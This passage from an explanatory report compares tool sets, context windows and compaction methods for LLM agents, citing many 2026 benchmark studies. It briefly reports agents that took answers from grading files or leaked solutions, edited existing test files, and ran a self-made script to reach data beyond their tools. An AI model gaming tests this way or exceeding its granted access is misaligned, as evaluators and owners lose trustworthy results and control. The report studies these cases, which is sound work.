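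Adding a calendar tool does not increase an agent's empowerment if the agent never sees the calendar, even though the agent can still use the tool to schedule meetings. The action space includes these unobserved effects, and an owner who is worried about harm needs to count them. Klyubin and colleagues allow an evaluator to replace the agent's observation with other things its actions affect, such as the state of the calendar.

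The original measure also assumes that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance, but an LLM agent reads each result before choosing its next action. According to *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025), Capdepuy extended the measure in 2011 to agents that choose their actions this way.

Empowerment describes the best possible use of the options, and this is a more important limit for evaluators. Two models with the same shell and permissions have the same empowerment, even if one of them never finds the right command. Measuring how much a model does with its tools therefore requires experiments.

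### A shell compared with typed tools

*Is Bash All You Need?* (Mak, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), named after a widely used shell, compared five sets of tools on office work. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 174 tasks from TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company with chat, file storage and simulated coworkers, and on 480 tasks from APEX-Agents, which covers investment banking, consulting and corporate law. TheAgentCompany has no typed tools for language models, so they wrote 60. For APEX-Agents they used 20 existing ones. The model, task text and stopping rules stayed the same across all five sets of tools.

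The table gives the average scores in percent, with credit for partly finished tasks:

| Tools | TheAgentCompany: Opus 4.8 | TheAgentCompany: GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents: Opus 4.8 | APEX-Agents: GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs that can only call typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| Shell and typed tools | 67.2 | 66.3 | 47.2 | 45.5 |
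| Shell, with a folder for tools the agent makes | 67.1 | 66.4 | 46.9 | 45.9 |

The shell alone beat typed tools by 21.8 to 24.5 points on TheAgentCompany and by 4.8 to 7.4 points on APEX-Agents, and it used 19% to 72% fewer tokens. Adding the typed tools to the shell changed the average score by −0.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +1.9) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +1.9). This fits the folder example if the typed tools did little that the shell could not already do. However, the intervals don't rule out a gain of about two points or a loss of two to three.

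One possible reason for the shell's advantage is that a single command can combine many operations. The second row of the table helps to test this, because there the model could write programs with loops and several calls that acted only through the typed tools. These programs beat separate calls to the same tools by an average of 3.5 points on TheAgentCompany but showed no detectable gain on APEX-Agents, so combining operations seems to explain only a small part of the advantage. The test is imperfect because 35% of the programs failed on TheAgentCompany, compared with 8% of shell calls, so the models may have been less used to writing them.

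The choice of tools made the most difference in software engineering and the least in corporate law. On APEX-Agents, whichever tools they had, agents failed mostly because they overlooked a requirement, misapplied a professional rule or got a number wrong.

### What narrow tools leave out

The 60 tools for TheAgentCompany did not cover everything the shell could reach, so the comparison does not show whether the shell itself or the wider access made the difference. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) separated the two with 729 tasks on three business platforms: ServiceNow for technical support, GitLab for software development and ERPNext for business administration.

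Some of their agents used typed tools from publicly available servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to agents. Others worked through a browser or a shell. A fourth type had a single tool that could send any request to the platform's application programming interface (API), which is what programs use to read and change the platform's data. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rates in percent were:

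| Tools | ServiceNow | GitLab | ERPNext | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools (83 for ServiceNow, 81 for GitLab, 7 for ERPNext) | 11.5 | 45.2 | 55.6 | 32.9 |
| Browser (21 tools) | 72.4 | 82.9 | 61.8 | 72.2 |
| Shell and files | 73.6 | 76.5 | 67.6 | 72.7 |
| One general API tool | 72.6 | 80.8 | 68.1 | 73.5 |

The agent with 83 tools did far worse on ServiceNow than the agent with one. For 210 of the 330 ServiceNow tasks, such as ordering a product or reading a chart, none of the 83 tools did what the task required. When Bechard and colleagues excluded the types of task that were impossible with the typed tools, Sonnet 4.6's overall gap between typed tools and a shell fell from 39.8 points to 21.1. Much of the remaining gap came from tools with too few inputs. For example, a tool that creates a support ticket may let the agent fill in only a few fields when the API accepts dozens.

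The general API tool closed the whole gap for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79.2% with the API tool and 78.7% with a shell. Bechard and colleagues conclude that most of the shell's advantage comes from flexible access to the API. Most of their tasks took only a few API requests. They expect the shell to matter more on larger jobs, where an agent can save long results in a file or change hundreds of records with one command.

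The result shows weaknesses in these particular catalogs, which Bechard and colleagues used without modification. Typed tools came closest to matching the shell on ERPNext, where seven general tools could create, read and update any kind of record. A careful developer could write 83 tools that cover more of ServiceNow, but the tool count would not show the improvement.

### When extra tools help

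Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, compared a shell alone with a larger set that also included the shell. The larger set added tools for reading, writing, editing, listing and searching files and for fetching web pages. A shell can do nearly all of this by itself, so the action space hardly changed. They tested four models on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The success rates in percent were:

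| Model | SWE-bench: all tools | SWE-bench: shell only | Terminal-Bench: all tools | Terminal-Bench: shell only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B | 25.2 | 10.2 | 13.5 | 3.4 |
| Nemotron 3 120B | 44.0 | 42.4 | 28.1 | 23.6 |
| Nemotron 3 550B | 65.8 | 69.4 | 44.9 | 50.6 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 68.6 | 45.4 | 37.1 | 43.8 |

Within the Nemotron family, the smallest model depended most on the extra tools, and the largest did slightly better without them. But Mistral Medium 3.5, which had the best SWE-bench score with all the tools, had the biggest loss without the extra ones, 23.2 points. With only a shell, it ended 32.8% of its SWE-bench runs without editing a file, compared with 1.2% with all the tools. A model that repairs software well with a full set of tools can therefore struggle to do so through a shell alone. On Terminal-Bench, Mistral solved six more tasks with only the shell,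 though this difference was not statistically significant.

The smallest Nemotron model often tried to call tools it did not have, which ended 66% of its shell-only runs on Terminal-Bench. Fan and colleagues think it was repeating patterns of tool use from its training. A file-editing tool is useful to such a model because the model knows how to call it, even though the tool adds almost nothing to the action space. The file tools also came with automatic error checks on Python files after each edit. Fan and colleagues therefore warn that they compared complete interfaces and did not isolate the effect of the number of tools.

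Bechard and colleagues replaced the shell with typed tools, while Fan and colleagues added typed tools to it. In Bechard and colleagues' study, two smaller open-weight models did better with the shell. Gemma 4 31B succeeded on 46.1% of tasks with a shell and 23.4% with typed tools, and Qwen 3.6 27B on 54.5% and 31.9%. These results don't necessarily conflict with Fan and colleagues', because a smaller model may do badly with a shell alone and even worse with only typed tools that lack what the task needs.

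Extra tools can also help a strong model by offering an easier route. On ServiceNow, Sonnet 4.6 solved 55 tasks with a shell that it could not solve with a browser, and 51 with a browser that it could not solve with a shell. One group of tasks required an administrator to act as another user. This takes two clicks in a browser, but through a shell the agent would have had to capture and resend the browser's session data, and none of the agents worked this out. The browser added little that was impossible with a shell, but it made some things much easier to find.

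Whether a model benefits from having both a shell and a browser depends on how well it chooses between them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 83.0% of the ServiceNow tasks with both, compared with 79.1% with only the shell and 77.6% with only the browser. Sonnet 4.6 solved 72.1% with both, slightly less than with either one alone. It made 82% of its calls through the browser, even when filtering lists, which took far fewer steps in the shell. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) gave typed tools to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and most models became more accurate and needed fewer steps.

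### Tools that agents make for themselves

An agent with a shell can write its own tools, so a count made before the run may soon be out of date. To test whether making tools helps, Mak and colleagues included a final condition in which agents worked through the tasks one after another and could save scripts for later use. Opus 4.8 made 21 tools on TheAgentCompany and used 12 of them in later tasks. On APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 made ten and reused all of them. Agents used one script, which extracts text from documents, in more than 250 runs.

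The scripts did not raise the scores. Compared with the shell alone, the average difference was −1.6 points on TheAgentCompany (95% confidence interval −3.6 to +0.3) and −0.2 points on APEX-Agents (−2.4 to +2.0). GPT-5.5's saved tools also failed more often than commands it wrote from scratch, partly because the model gave them the wrong inputs. A script written in a shell can only do what the shell could already do. At best it saves the agent from repeating work, and the models in this study could apparently redo that work quickly.

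Bechard and colleagues got a more favorable result when they let agents keep notes and procedures, which they call skills. Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose by 5.3 points on ERPNext, 3.4 on ServiceNow and 1.6 on GitLab, and its average cost on ServiceNow fell by 43.7%. The skill files mostly recorded facts the agent had learned by trial and error, such as which values a field accepts or that a field's name means the opposite of its label. This suggests that the agent gained more from remembering the platform's peculiarities than from having new functions.

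The cost saving is more convincing than the higher success rates. With 207 tasks, the standard error of the ERPNext success rate is about three percentage points. The researchers also ran each platform's tasks only once, in a fixed order. A different order could give a different result, because a note helps only with the tasks that come after it.

### How large catalogs cause errors

Even tools that a model never uses take up space, because the harness normally puts every tool definition into the working context. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, measured this for Alibaba Cloud's tools. The definitions of 120 networking tools took 56,000 tokens with the model that used the fewest and 166,000 with others, or roughly 470 to 1,400 tokens per tool. At the higher figure, the agent in the failing-test example would have only 34,000 of its 200,000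 tokens left for everything else. Even models with million-token context windows had room for only about 600 to 800 of these tools, and Alibaba's security service alone needs more than 921.

Models also made more mistakes as the list grew, even before the space ran out. They chose the wrong tool or wrote invalid inputs more often, and the share of requests for which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. Li and colleagues compare this with the general loss of accuracy in long contexts.

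Another problem with large catalogs is that they contain similar tools. Gillespie and Perry (2026) studied this in *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, using 584 tools from a commercial writing and office assistant, including several for email, project management and text editing. They gave models requests such as "email the team about Monday's deadline" and checked which tools the models chose.

They scored the choices with F1, which combines precision (the share of chosen tools that suit the request) and recall (the share of suitable tools that the model chose):

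*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*.

When the catalog grew from 51 tools to 584, average F1 fell from 58.2% to 42.1% for GPT-5.4 and from 66.3% to 45.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4's recall fell from 55% to 37%, while its precision fell only from 68% to 60%, so its F1 dropped mainly because it missed more of the suitable tools.

To separate confusion from the difficulty of searching a long list, Gillespie and Perry also gave the model only 20 tools at a time, including all the suitable ones and others chosen at random. F1 was much higher, but it still fell from 79.0% to 68.8% as the full catalog grew. List length cannot explain this fall, because the list always had 20 tools.

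Part of the fall comes from how F1 is calculated. The average number of suitable tools per request doubled from 1.6 to 3.2. A model that picks one suitable tool scores 100% if it is the only one, but 50% if there are three, because its recall is then a third. That lower score makes no difference to a user who wants to send an email and needs only one email tool. But precision also fell, which this effect cannot explain, so the models did confuse some tools.

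In practice, nobody knows in advance which tools are suitable, so the harness has to search for them. Gillespie and Perry tested a search that shows the model the 20 tools whose descriptions best match the request. With 584 tools, this raised GPT-5.4's F1 from 42.1% to 52.5%. The model also chose at least one suitable tool for 80% of requests, up from 69%. On 1,435 real user requests, three models gained 10 to 17 points. But in about 9% of cases, the search left out the tools the model needed.

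A longer shortlist would miss fewer tools but give the model more to confuse. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose the length of the list for each request. On ToolBench, a set of 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five missed every tool that the search ranked sixth or lower, while the program found 16.7% of those ranked between sixth and twentieth. Overall, however, the fixed list included the right tool slightly more often, in 64.7% of cases against 61.9%. The program's main benefit was that its lists were usually shorter. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the right tool 93.1% of the time with these lists and 87.1% of the time with the fixed list.

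A search of this kind also takes a decision away from the model. An owner may permit 584 tools, but for each request the model can choose only among the 20 that the harness shows it. If the right tool is not among them, the model may seem unable to do the task.

The evidence does not show that long lists always do harm. When a request named the tool, as in "send a Gmail", F1 stayed above 90% at every catalog size. Mak and colleagues' models did about as well with a shell and 60 typed tools as with a shell alone, but 60 is a fairly small number, and the models could fall back on the shell if no typed tool seemed right. In Gillespie and Perry's catalog, searching became worthwhile above roughly 180 tools, but a catalog with fewer similar tools could probably grow larger first. Gillespie and Perry tested only a single choice of tool. An agent in a loop can notice that it has called the wrong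 tool and try another, although this uses some of its budget.

### A census of 177,000 tools

For *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026. The study sorts the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyze it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file or sending money. The study also separates tools with a narrow purpose from general ones, such as a tool that controls a browser.

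Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Action tools grew from 27% to 65% of use over the 16 months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a summary of the study, gives 24% as the starting figure. General-purpose tools rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 95% of those downloads were of tools that could take actions. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later.

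These shares are more informative than the total. Two calendar tools from different developers count as two, although an agent with both can do little more than an agent with one. A tool that operates a whole computer counts the same as one that searches for concert tickets. The total also leaves out tools that are part of a harness, such as the shell in Codex, and coding agents may do much of their work with these.

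Stein measured use by downloads, which he could observe for 3,854 servers with 42,498 tools. A download doesn't show whether an agent ever called the tool or whether a person had to approve the call. The growth in action tools shows that developers increasingly want agents that can change things, but it is weaker evidence of what agents do.

Stein distinguishes the action space, which an agent's tools define, from its autonomy, which depends on how its developers and users have configured it.

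### What a tool count says about autonomy

Stein's distinction is right about autonomy, but a list of tools does not fully define the action space either. In 12 of Bechard and colleagues' ServiceNow tasks, an agent with only typed tools reached data that none of those tools exposed. It used the tools to create a script on the platform and then ran it there. Bechard and colleagues argue that the agent's account permissions are a better place to set limits than its list of commands, because one permitted command can give access to everything the account can reach.

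Network access can widen the action space in ways testers do not expect. While Mak and colleagues were developing their experiment, some agents with a shell found the grading programs in TheAgentCompany's public repository and took the answers from them. Others read the files that controlled the simulated coworkers instead of asking the coworkers. The researchers blocked access to the repository and encrypted the files before the reported runs. The agents had the same shell before and after, so counting their tools would not have shown the difference in what they could do.

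The number of tools is a poor measure of granted autonomy unless the agent's permissions are also known. If the owner of the earlier agent with 100 narrow tools stopped requiring approval for every call, the agent would have much more freedom with the same tools. The number is also a weak sign of unaided capability. Adding the same file tools raised Mistral's score by 23 points on one benchmark, but its score on the other was lower with them.

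The number of tools is useful mainly when the reader also knows what each tool lets the agent do. Suppose the evaluator of the price library adds ten tools for reading and editing files. The agent may work better or worse, but it can do almost nothing new, because its shell could already edit files. If the evaluator instead connects the shell to the internet, the number of tools stays the same, but the agent can now download the published fix, contact other computers or post the company's code online.

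## How context length matters

Experiments only partly support the idea that a longer context window makes an agent more autonomous. An agent that still has its whole history should need fewer reminders from a person, and agents do perform worse when the window is very small. But some also perform worse when it is very large, and a short working context can help an agent run for longer.

### Two ways context limits a run

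An agent can fill its context window before it finishes a task. A larger window then helps, but only if the budget lasts long enough for the agent to use the extra space. In the failing-test example, the budget runs out after about 30 turns, long before the window is full.

Accuracy can also fall long before the window is full. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Du and colleagues that found drops of 13.9% to 85% as contexts grew, even though all the necessary information was still present. Researchers call this context rot. *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of it to leftover text, such as outdated search results and the model's own early mistakes, that influences what the model writes next. A model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails if its context contains its own flawed attempt.

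A larger window therefore gives an agent more room but also lets the context grow to lengths at which the model is less accurate.

### Compaction step by step

Harnesses use compaction against both problems. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, describe a common form of it:

1. Before each call, the harness compares the length of the working context with a trigger length.
2. If the context has reached that length, the harness asks the model to summarize its progress, its key observations and a possible next step.
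3. The harness builds a new context from the system prompt and task, the summary, and the last one or more turns in full.
4. The agent continues from the new context. The next compaction summarizes the old summary together with the turns since then, so a fact from early in the run has to survive every compaction.

Suppose the harness in the failing-test example compacts the context whenever it reaches 16,000 tokens, and each new context starts with 4,000. The budget then lasts for about 48 turns instead of 30, because each call resends less text. This estimate accounts for rereading the full 16,000 tokens to write each summary.

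Many harnesses compact the context only when the window is nearly full. According to *Slipstream*, Anthropic recommends compacting much earlier, at roughly 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads and 50,000 to 100,000 for more complex ones. A rule based only on length can still trigger compaction at a bad moment, for example when the agent has checked three of the four facts it needs.

Li and colleagues let the model choose the moment. After every few tool calls, the harness asks the model whether to compact now and gives it a list of conditions, such as having just settled a sub-question. The researchers compared this with simpler methods on three sets of web research questions. The table shows average accuracy in percent:

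| What the harness keeps | GLM-4.7-Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 | MiMo-V2-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 36.6 | 54.6 | 48.9 |
| Nothing but the question | 38.2 | 57.5 | 52.1 |
| The last three turns | 41.2 | 59.6 | 55.4 |
| A summary, at a fixed length | 41.5 | 59.3 | 54.7 |
| A summary, when the model decides | 46.4 | 63.9 | 59.2 |

Even when the harness deleted everything agents had found and made them start again, they did better than when it kept the full history. Both limits probably contributed, because the runs with a full history also ended when the window was full. Without the list of conditions, GLM-4.7-Flash compacted at worse moments and scored only 41.0%, about the same as with a fixed trigger.

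### What compaction loses

*Slipstream* gives examples from real runs. One agent was looking for a first name shared by two people. It had three candidates and had partly verified one of them, Tom. The summary listed only the other two, and the agent never returned to Tom, which was the right answer. Another agent had finished removing a function from one file and was supposed to leave a second file alone. The summary turned this into an instruction to remove the function everywhere, and the agent broke the code.

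Omissions like the first example caused about 90% of the compaction failures that Chen, Pan and colleagues found. These omissions are hard to notice because the agent gets no error message and its next steps are consistent with the faulty summary. Their remedy lets the agent continue with its full history while a model writes the summary, then checks whether the summary contains what the agent used in the meantime. This raised accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points over ordinary compaction.

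In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well twelve models write such summaries. They selected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three runs. They interrupted a successful run partway through, had one of the twelve models shorten the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the original agent continue from the summary. The agent could take only as many further actions as the successful run had needed. It finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with summaries from the best model, Claude Opus 5.

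Compaction may not account for the whole drop from 100%. A task that an agent solves 80% of the time has a 51% chance of passing a three-run screening (0.8³), but the agent will still fail it in a fifth of later attempts. The limit on actions also allows no unnecessary steps. In ordinary use, a harness would rarely need to compact the programming tasks' histories, which averaged 8,800 tokens in full. The result is therefore better read as a stress test than as an estimate of how much compaction usually lowers performance.

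In failed runs, the agent was 18.2 percentage points more likely to repeat work it had already done if the summary had left out something critical. Summaries that presented a guess as fact were more common in failed runs that ended early (56.7%) than in those that used up their actions (46.0%).

### Very large and very small windows

If compaction were the main problem, a context window large enough to avoid it should help. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 420 programming tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. Each agent worked through up to 40 tasks from the same code repository in a single session. The agent kept its conversation and its own files, while the harness reset the repository to the right version before each task. For comparison, the same models did each task in a fresh session.

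The table shows the success rate in fresh sessions and how far each model's success rate in the long sessions differed from it, in percentage points:

| Model | Fresh sessions | Long session, 200K window | Long session, 1M window |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.8% | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.0% | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 50.4% | −6.1 | −15.1 |

All three models did worse with the million-token window than with the 200,000-token window. On these tasks, keeping nearly all of the history was more harmful than repeatedly summarizing it. In GPT-5.4's sessions, the harness compacted the history a median of seven times per repository with the smaller window and at most once with the larger one, where the context grew to about 900,000 tokens.

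The models may have failed partly because they worked differently in long sessions, as well as because they couldn't find information in a long context. Even with the 200,000-token window, they looked at 24% to 32% fewer files per task in long sessions and began editing sooner. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 apparently knew the code well enough from earlier tasks to do this safely, but DeepSeek v4 Pro made broad edits early and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in fresh sessions. With the million-token window, all three models did even less work per task. Froger and colleagues do not separate the effect of reduced effort from that of the long context itself.

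The experiment also used many separate tasks, so most of the history was irrelevant to the current one. An agent that spends 900,000 tokens on one task might benefit more from keeping its history.

Froger and colleagues also tested a smaller window, on simulated smartphone tasks from GAIA2. The Search tasks ask the agent to find information, and the Execution tasks ask it to change something, such as a calendar. In fresh sessions, the success rates in percent were:

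| Model | Search, 200K | Search, 32K | Execution, 200K | Execution, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 83.2 | 75.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 | 87.9 | 70.9 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 | 77.0 | 70.1 | 58.4 |

Shrinking the context window lowered every model's score by 2 to 12 points. With 200,000 tokens, the harness never had to summarize the history, while with 32,000 it did so about once every two tasks. The effect was less consistent when the agents did several GAIA2 tasks in one session. GPT-5.4's Search score fell from 92.1% to 84.4%, but Opus 4.6's rose from 86.2% to 88.4%, which is within the margin of error.

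How well a model handles a long history depends partly on its training. Muse Glimmer-30B, a smaller model, solved 45.8% of the programming tasks in fresh sessions but only 25.6% in long ones. Froger and colleagues then trained it on series of GAIA2-style tasks, each starting with a long history from earlier tasks. Its score in the long programming sessions rose to 42.0%, although the training included no programming and the context window was still 200,000 tokens.

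### Separating the window from the length of the run

If enlarging the context window also lets the agent do more work, it is unclear which change affected the result. Jiang and colleagues avoided this by fixing the total interaction at 128,000 tokens and dividing it into eight stretches of 16,000 tokens, four of 32,000, two of 64,000, or one of 128,000 without compaction. They used a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on web research questions from BrowseComp-Plus and programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

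They also trained the model to work with its own summaries. After a compaction, their method compares the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens with the compacted context (*P*) and with the full history (*Q*). The difference is

*D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]*,

summed over the possible tokens *x*. It is zero if compaction has changed nothing. Suppose that, with the full history, the model would run the tests with a probability of 90% and edit a file with a probability of 10%. If each has a probability of 50% after compaction, *D* is about 0.74 bits (treating each action as one token). The training rewards the model for solving the task and for keeping this difference small in everything it writes until the next compaction.

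The success rates in percent were:

| Extra training | Window | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128K, no compaction | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| None | 32K, with compaction | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| Rewarded for success only | 128K, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |
| Rewarded for success only | 32K, with compaction | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | 32K, with compaction | 62.8 | 51.1 |

Without extra training, the model scored 8.5 points lower in research and 4 points lower in programming with the smaller window. With RECAP, the research score at 32,000 tokens was only one point below the best result at 128,000, but the gap in programming was still more than four points.

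Jiang and colleagues then tested the trained models with the other windows. The RECAP model's score on the research questions changed little, staying between 60% and 63% with windows from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens when the total interaction stayed the same. A model trained with 128,000 tokens and no compaction did well at that length but much worse with short windows. It is uncertain whether the RECAP result holds for larger models or longer runs.

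An agent with a shorter working context can even run for longer. In *LEXIHORIZON*, Nong, Wen and Liu (2026) trained two versions of a search agent. One kept every search result and web page in its context. The other kept all its reasoning and tool calls but only the five latest results, and the harness replaced older results with a marker.

| Measure | All results kept | Latest five kept |
|---|---|---|
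| Average tool calls per run | 29.5 | 54.9 |
| Average working context at the end | 51,255 tokens | 19,303 tokens |
| 95th percentile of that context | 120,819 tokens | 28,325 tokens |
| Accuracy on XBench | 49.6% | 59.8% |
| Accuracy on WebWalkerQA | 30.0% | 35.9% |
| Accuracy on BrowseComp-ZH | 31.6% | 38.5% |

The 95th percentile is the length that only one run in 20 exceeded. The second agent made nearly twice as many tool calls as the first, yet even its long runs ended with less text in the context than the first agent's average run. An evaluator who judged run length by context size would wrongly conclude that the first agent's runs were longer.

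The two agents were trained separately, so the difference in tool calls does not come only from the shorter context during the test. In training, both agents could earn a small bonus for tool calls in runs with at least a partly correct answer, but only the one with the shorter context learned to search much more.

Dropping old results also lost evidence in some runs. In 55 runs, a deleted result contained evidence for the answer, and in 44 of them the agent had recorded that evidence in its reasoning. The other 11 runs, where the evidence was lost, all had more than 40 tool calls.

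Nong and colleagues also found that too small a context budget can hurt an agent's performance. When they halved the budget from 128,000 tokens to 64,000, the share of runs with a valid answer fell from 99.9% to 67.0%, and accuracy on XBench fell to 22.8%. Much of the harm occurred during training, when runs kept hitting the limit and the agent shifted towards short, incomplete searches.

### Small contexts make agents less consistent

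Average success rates can understate the harm from compaction. If an agent attempts each task three times, pass@3 is the share of tasks it solves at least once, and pass^3 is the share it solves all three times. Suppose that, with its full history, an agent solves eight of ten tasks in every run and never solves the other two. Its average success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 80%. With a smaller window, it solves four of those eight tasks in every run and the other four in two runs out of three. Pass@3 is still 80%, but the average success rate falls to 67% and pass^3 falls to 40%.

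*Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3 on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a set of simulated apps that agents operate through code. Each model ran three times per task, with the full history and with smaller and smaller context windows. As the windows shrank, the share of tasks solved in all three runs (pass^3) fell much faster than the share solved in at least one (pass@3), and the agents needed more steps.

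Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If an agent has a 90% chance of solving a task in any one run, its chance of solving it at least once in three runs is 99.9%, and its chance of solving it every time is 72.9%. If the chance per run falls to 70%, these figures become 97.3% and 34.3%. Anything that makes a good agent somewhat less reliable will therefore lower pass^3, the chance of success in all three runs, much more than the chance of at least one success.

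This kind of arithmetic cannot explain one result in *No Reset*. GPT-5.4's average success rate on the programming tasks was almost the same in fresh and long sessions, and its pass@3 was 60.2% in both. But its pass^3 fell from 44.5% in fresh sessions to 36.9% in long ones, so the share of tasks it solved in some runs but not others rose from 15.7% to 23.3%.

To find out which compactions harm a run, Min and colleagues saved the state of the apps at 197 compactions. From each saved state, they continued the run nine times with the full history and nine times with the summary. The summary made the rest of the run longer in 151 cases, usually by only a few steps. In 11 cases, it lowered the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. Some harmful compactions happened in runs that succeeded anyway, so an evaluator who looks only at failed runs would miss them.

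Missing facts may not be the main cause. A second study on AppWorld, *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared summarizing old messages with dropping the oldest ones. Dropping them worked as well or slightly better at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summaries did better only at the tightest limit, with a success rate of 72.8% against 42.2%. An agent in AppWorld can look up most facts again, so forgetting them does little harm until the context is very small.

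Summaries seem to make agents lose track of where they are in the task. The researchers took the last decision in each run and sampled the agent's next action with the full history, with only the most recent messages and with a summary, limiting the last two to 2,000 tokens. The agent correctly recognized that it was time to stop in some form in 77.2% of samples with the recent messages, 66.6% with the full history and 44.6% with the summary. Agents also repeated more actions after compaction, and more of their actions failed.

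This matters because an agent working alone usually gets one run, with nobody to notice a failure and start another. Pass@3 would be a fair guide only if someone or something could pick out the successful run. An agent that can finish most tasks but finishes only a few of them every time still needs supervision.

### When memory outside the context can replace it

An agent can also store its progress in files, or look up information again when it needs it. *CompAct-Bench* shows how much this depends on the task. For programming tasks, Chen and colleagues also let the agent continue without any history or summary, either from the original repository or from the repository as it stood at the interruption. The table gives success rates in percent:

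| Point of interruption | Programming: original repository, no summary | Programming: saved repository, no summary | Programming: saved repository and summary | Web research: summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 48.5 | 66.7 | 64.0 | 52.9 |
| 50% | 35.5 | 58.1 | 72.7 | 42.6 |
| 75% | 15.6 | 71.9 | 86.1 | 34.6 |

When the agent lost its entire history three quarters of the way through a programming run, it still finished 71.9% of the tasks, because most of its work was in the repository. When it had to start again from the original repository with the few actions that remained, it finished 15.6%. Giving the agent a summary of its history did not help a quarter of the way through, but added more than 14 percentage points at both later interruptions, perhaps because by then the agent had tried and rejected repairs that the code does not show.

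In web research, the agent's findings existed only in its context, so it had more to lose when the interruption came later, and the success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. An agent that wrote its findings to a file might have lost less, but it would have had to recognize which findings mattered.

Some agents start using outside memory without being told to. In *No Reset*, the agents wrote Python scripts to filter large tool results before they reached the context. When the context window shrank from 200,000 tokens to 32,000, the share of Opus 4.6's tool calls that ran Python rose from 2.1% to 9.5% in fresh sessions. In long sessions, agents could reuse their scripts on later tasks.

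Files can carry an agent's mistakes into later tasks, as well as its progress. One agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, and it kept using the script in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Runs with scripts that stopped at a fixed number succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs with scripts that checked whether they had everything. The comparison does not adjust for differences between models and tasks, so the scripts may not explain the whole gap.

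### Context length and autonomy

Context length limits how long an agent can work unaided when it needs details that exist only in its history and cannot predict which ones. Suppose an agent must find contradictory statements in 300 customer interviews. A remark in the tenth interview may become important only in the 250th, so a summary written in between could easily leave it out. The agent would need a context window that fits all the interviews and a model that stays accurate at that length, or it would have to search the originals again.

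An agent that updates 300 functions in a code library depends much less on its context. If it keeps a list of finished functions and runs the tests after each change, a new agent could take over at almost any point. An evaluator can check this as Chen and colleagues did, by deleting the history partway through and letting the agent continue from the files. If the agent succeeds as often as it does with its full history, a longer window is unlikely to let it work unaided for longer, and the limit is more likely to be the budget or the model's skill.

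A large context window or a good set of files does not change how much autonomy the owner grants an agent. An agent with a million-token window that needs a person to approve every command has less autonomy than one with a 16,000-token window that can delete files without approval.

A long history can, however, change how an agent uses the freedom it already has. In a pilot run for *No Reset*, a configuration mistake left the official solutions in the repository's hidden history. Agents in long sessions found them during the early tasks and reached a 100% success rate by the third task. Agents in fresh sessions had the same access but never exploited it.

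Compaction can also remove limits that exist only as text. The harness normally keeps the original task word for word, but the next summary may omit an instruction that a user gives halfway through, such as "leave the second file alone". If the harness itself blocks changes to that file, the limit still applies even if the summary omits the instruction.

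## How token, time and money budgets matter

The agent in the failing-test example runs out of budget after about 30 turns, long before its context window is full. A larger budget would let it continue, but whether that helps depends on the model and the task. How much more work a larger budget allows depends on what the cap counts.

### What a cap counts

A token cap can count every token, only the tokens the model writes, or a weighted total. The choice makes a big difference because the harness resends the whole working context on every turn. Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026), in *Agent in a Bottle*, use a weighted total because some tokens cost more to process than others:

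*cost = new input + cached input / 10 + 2 × output*.

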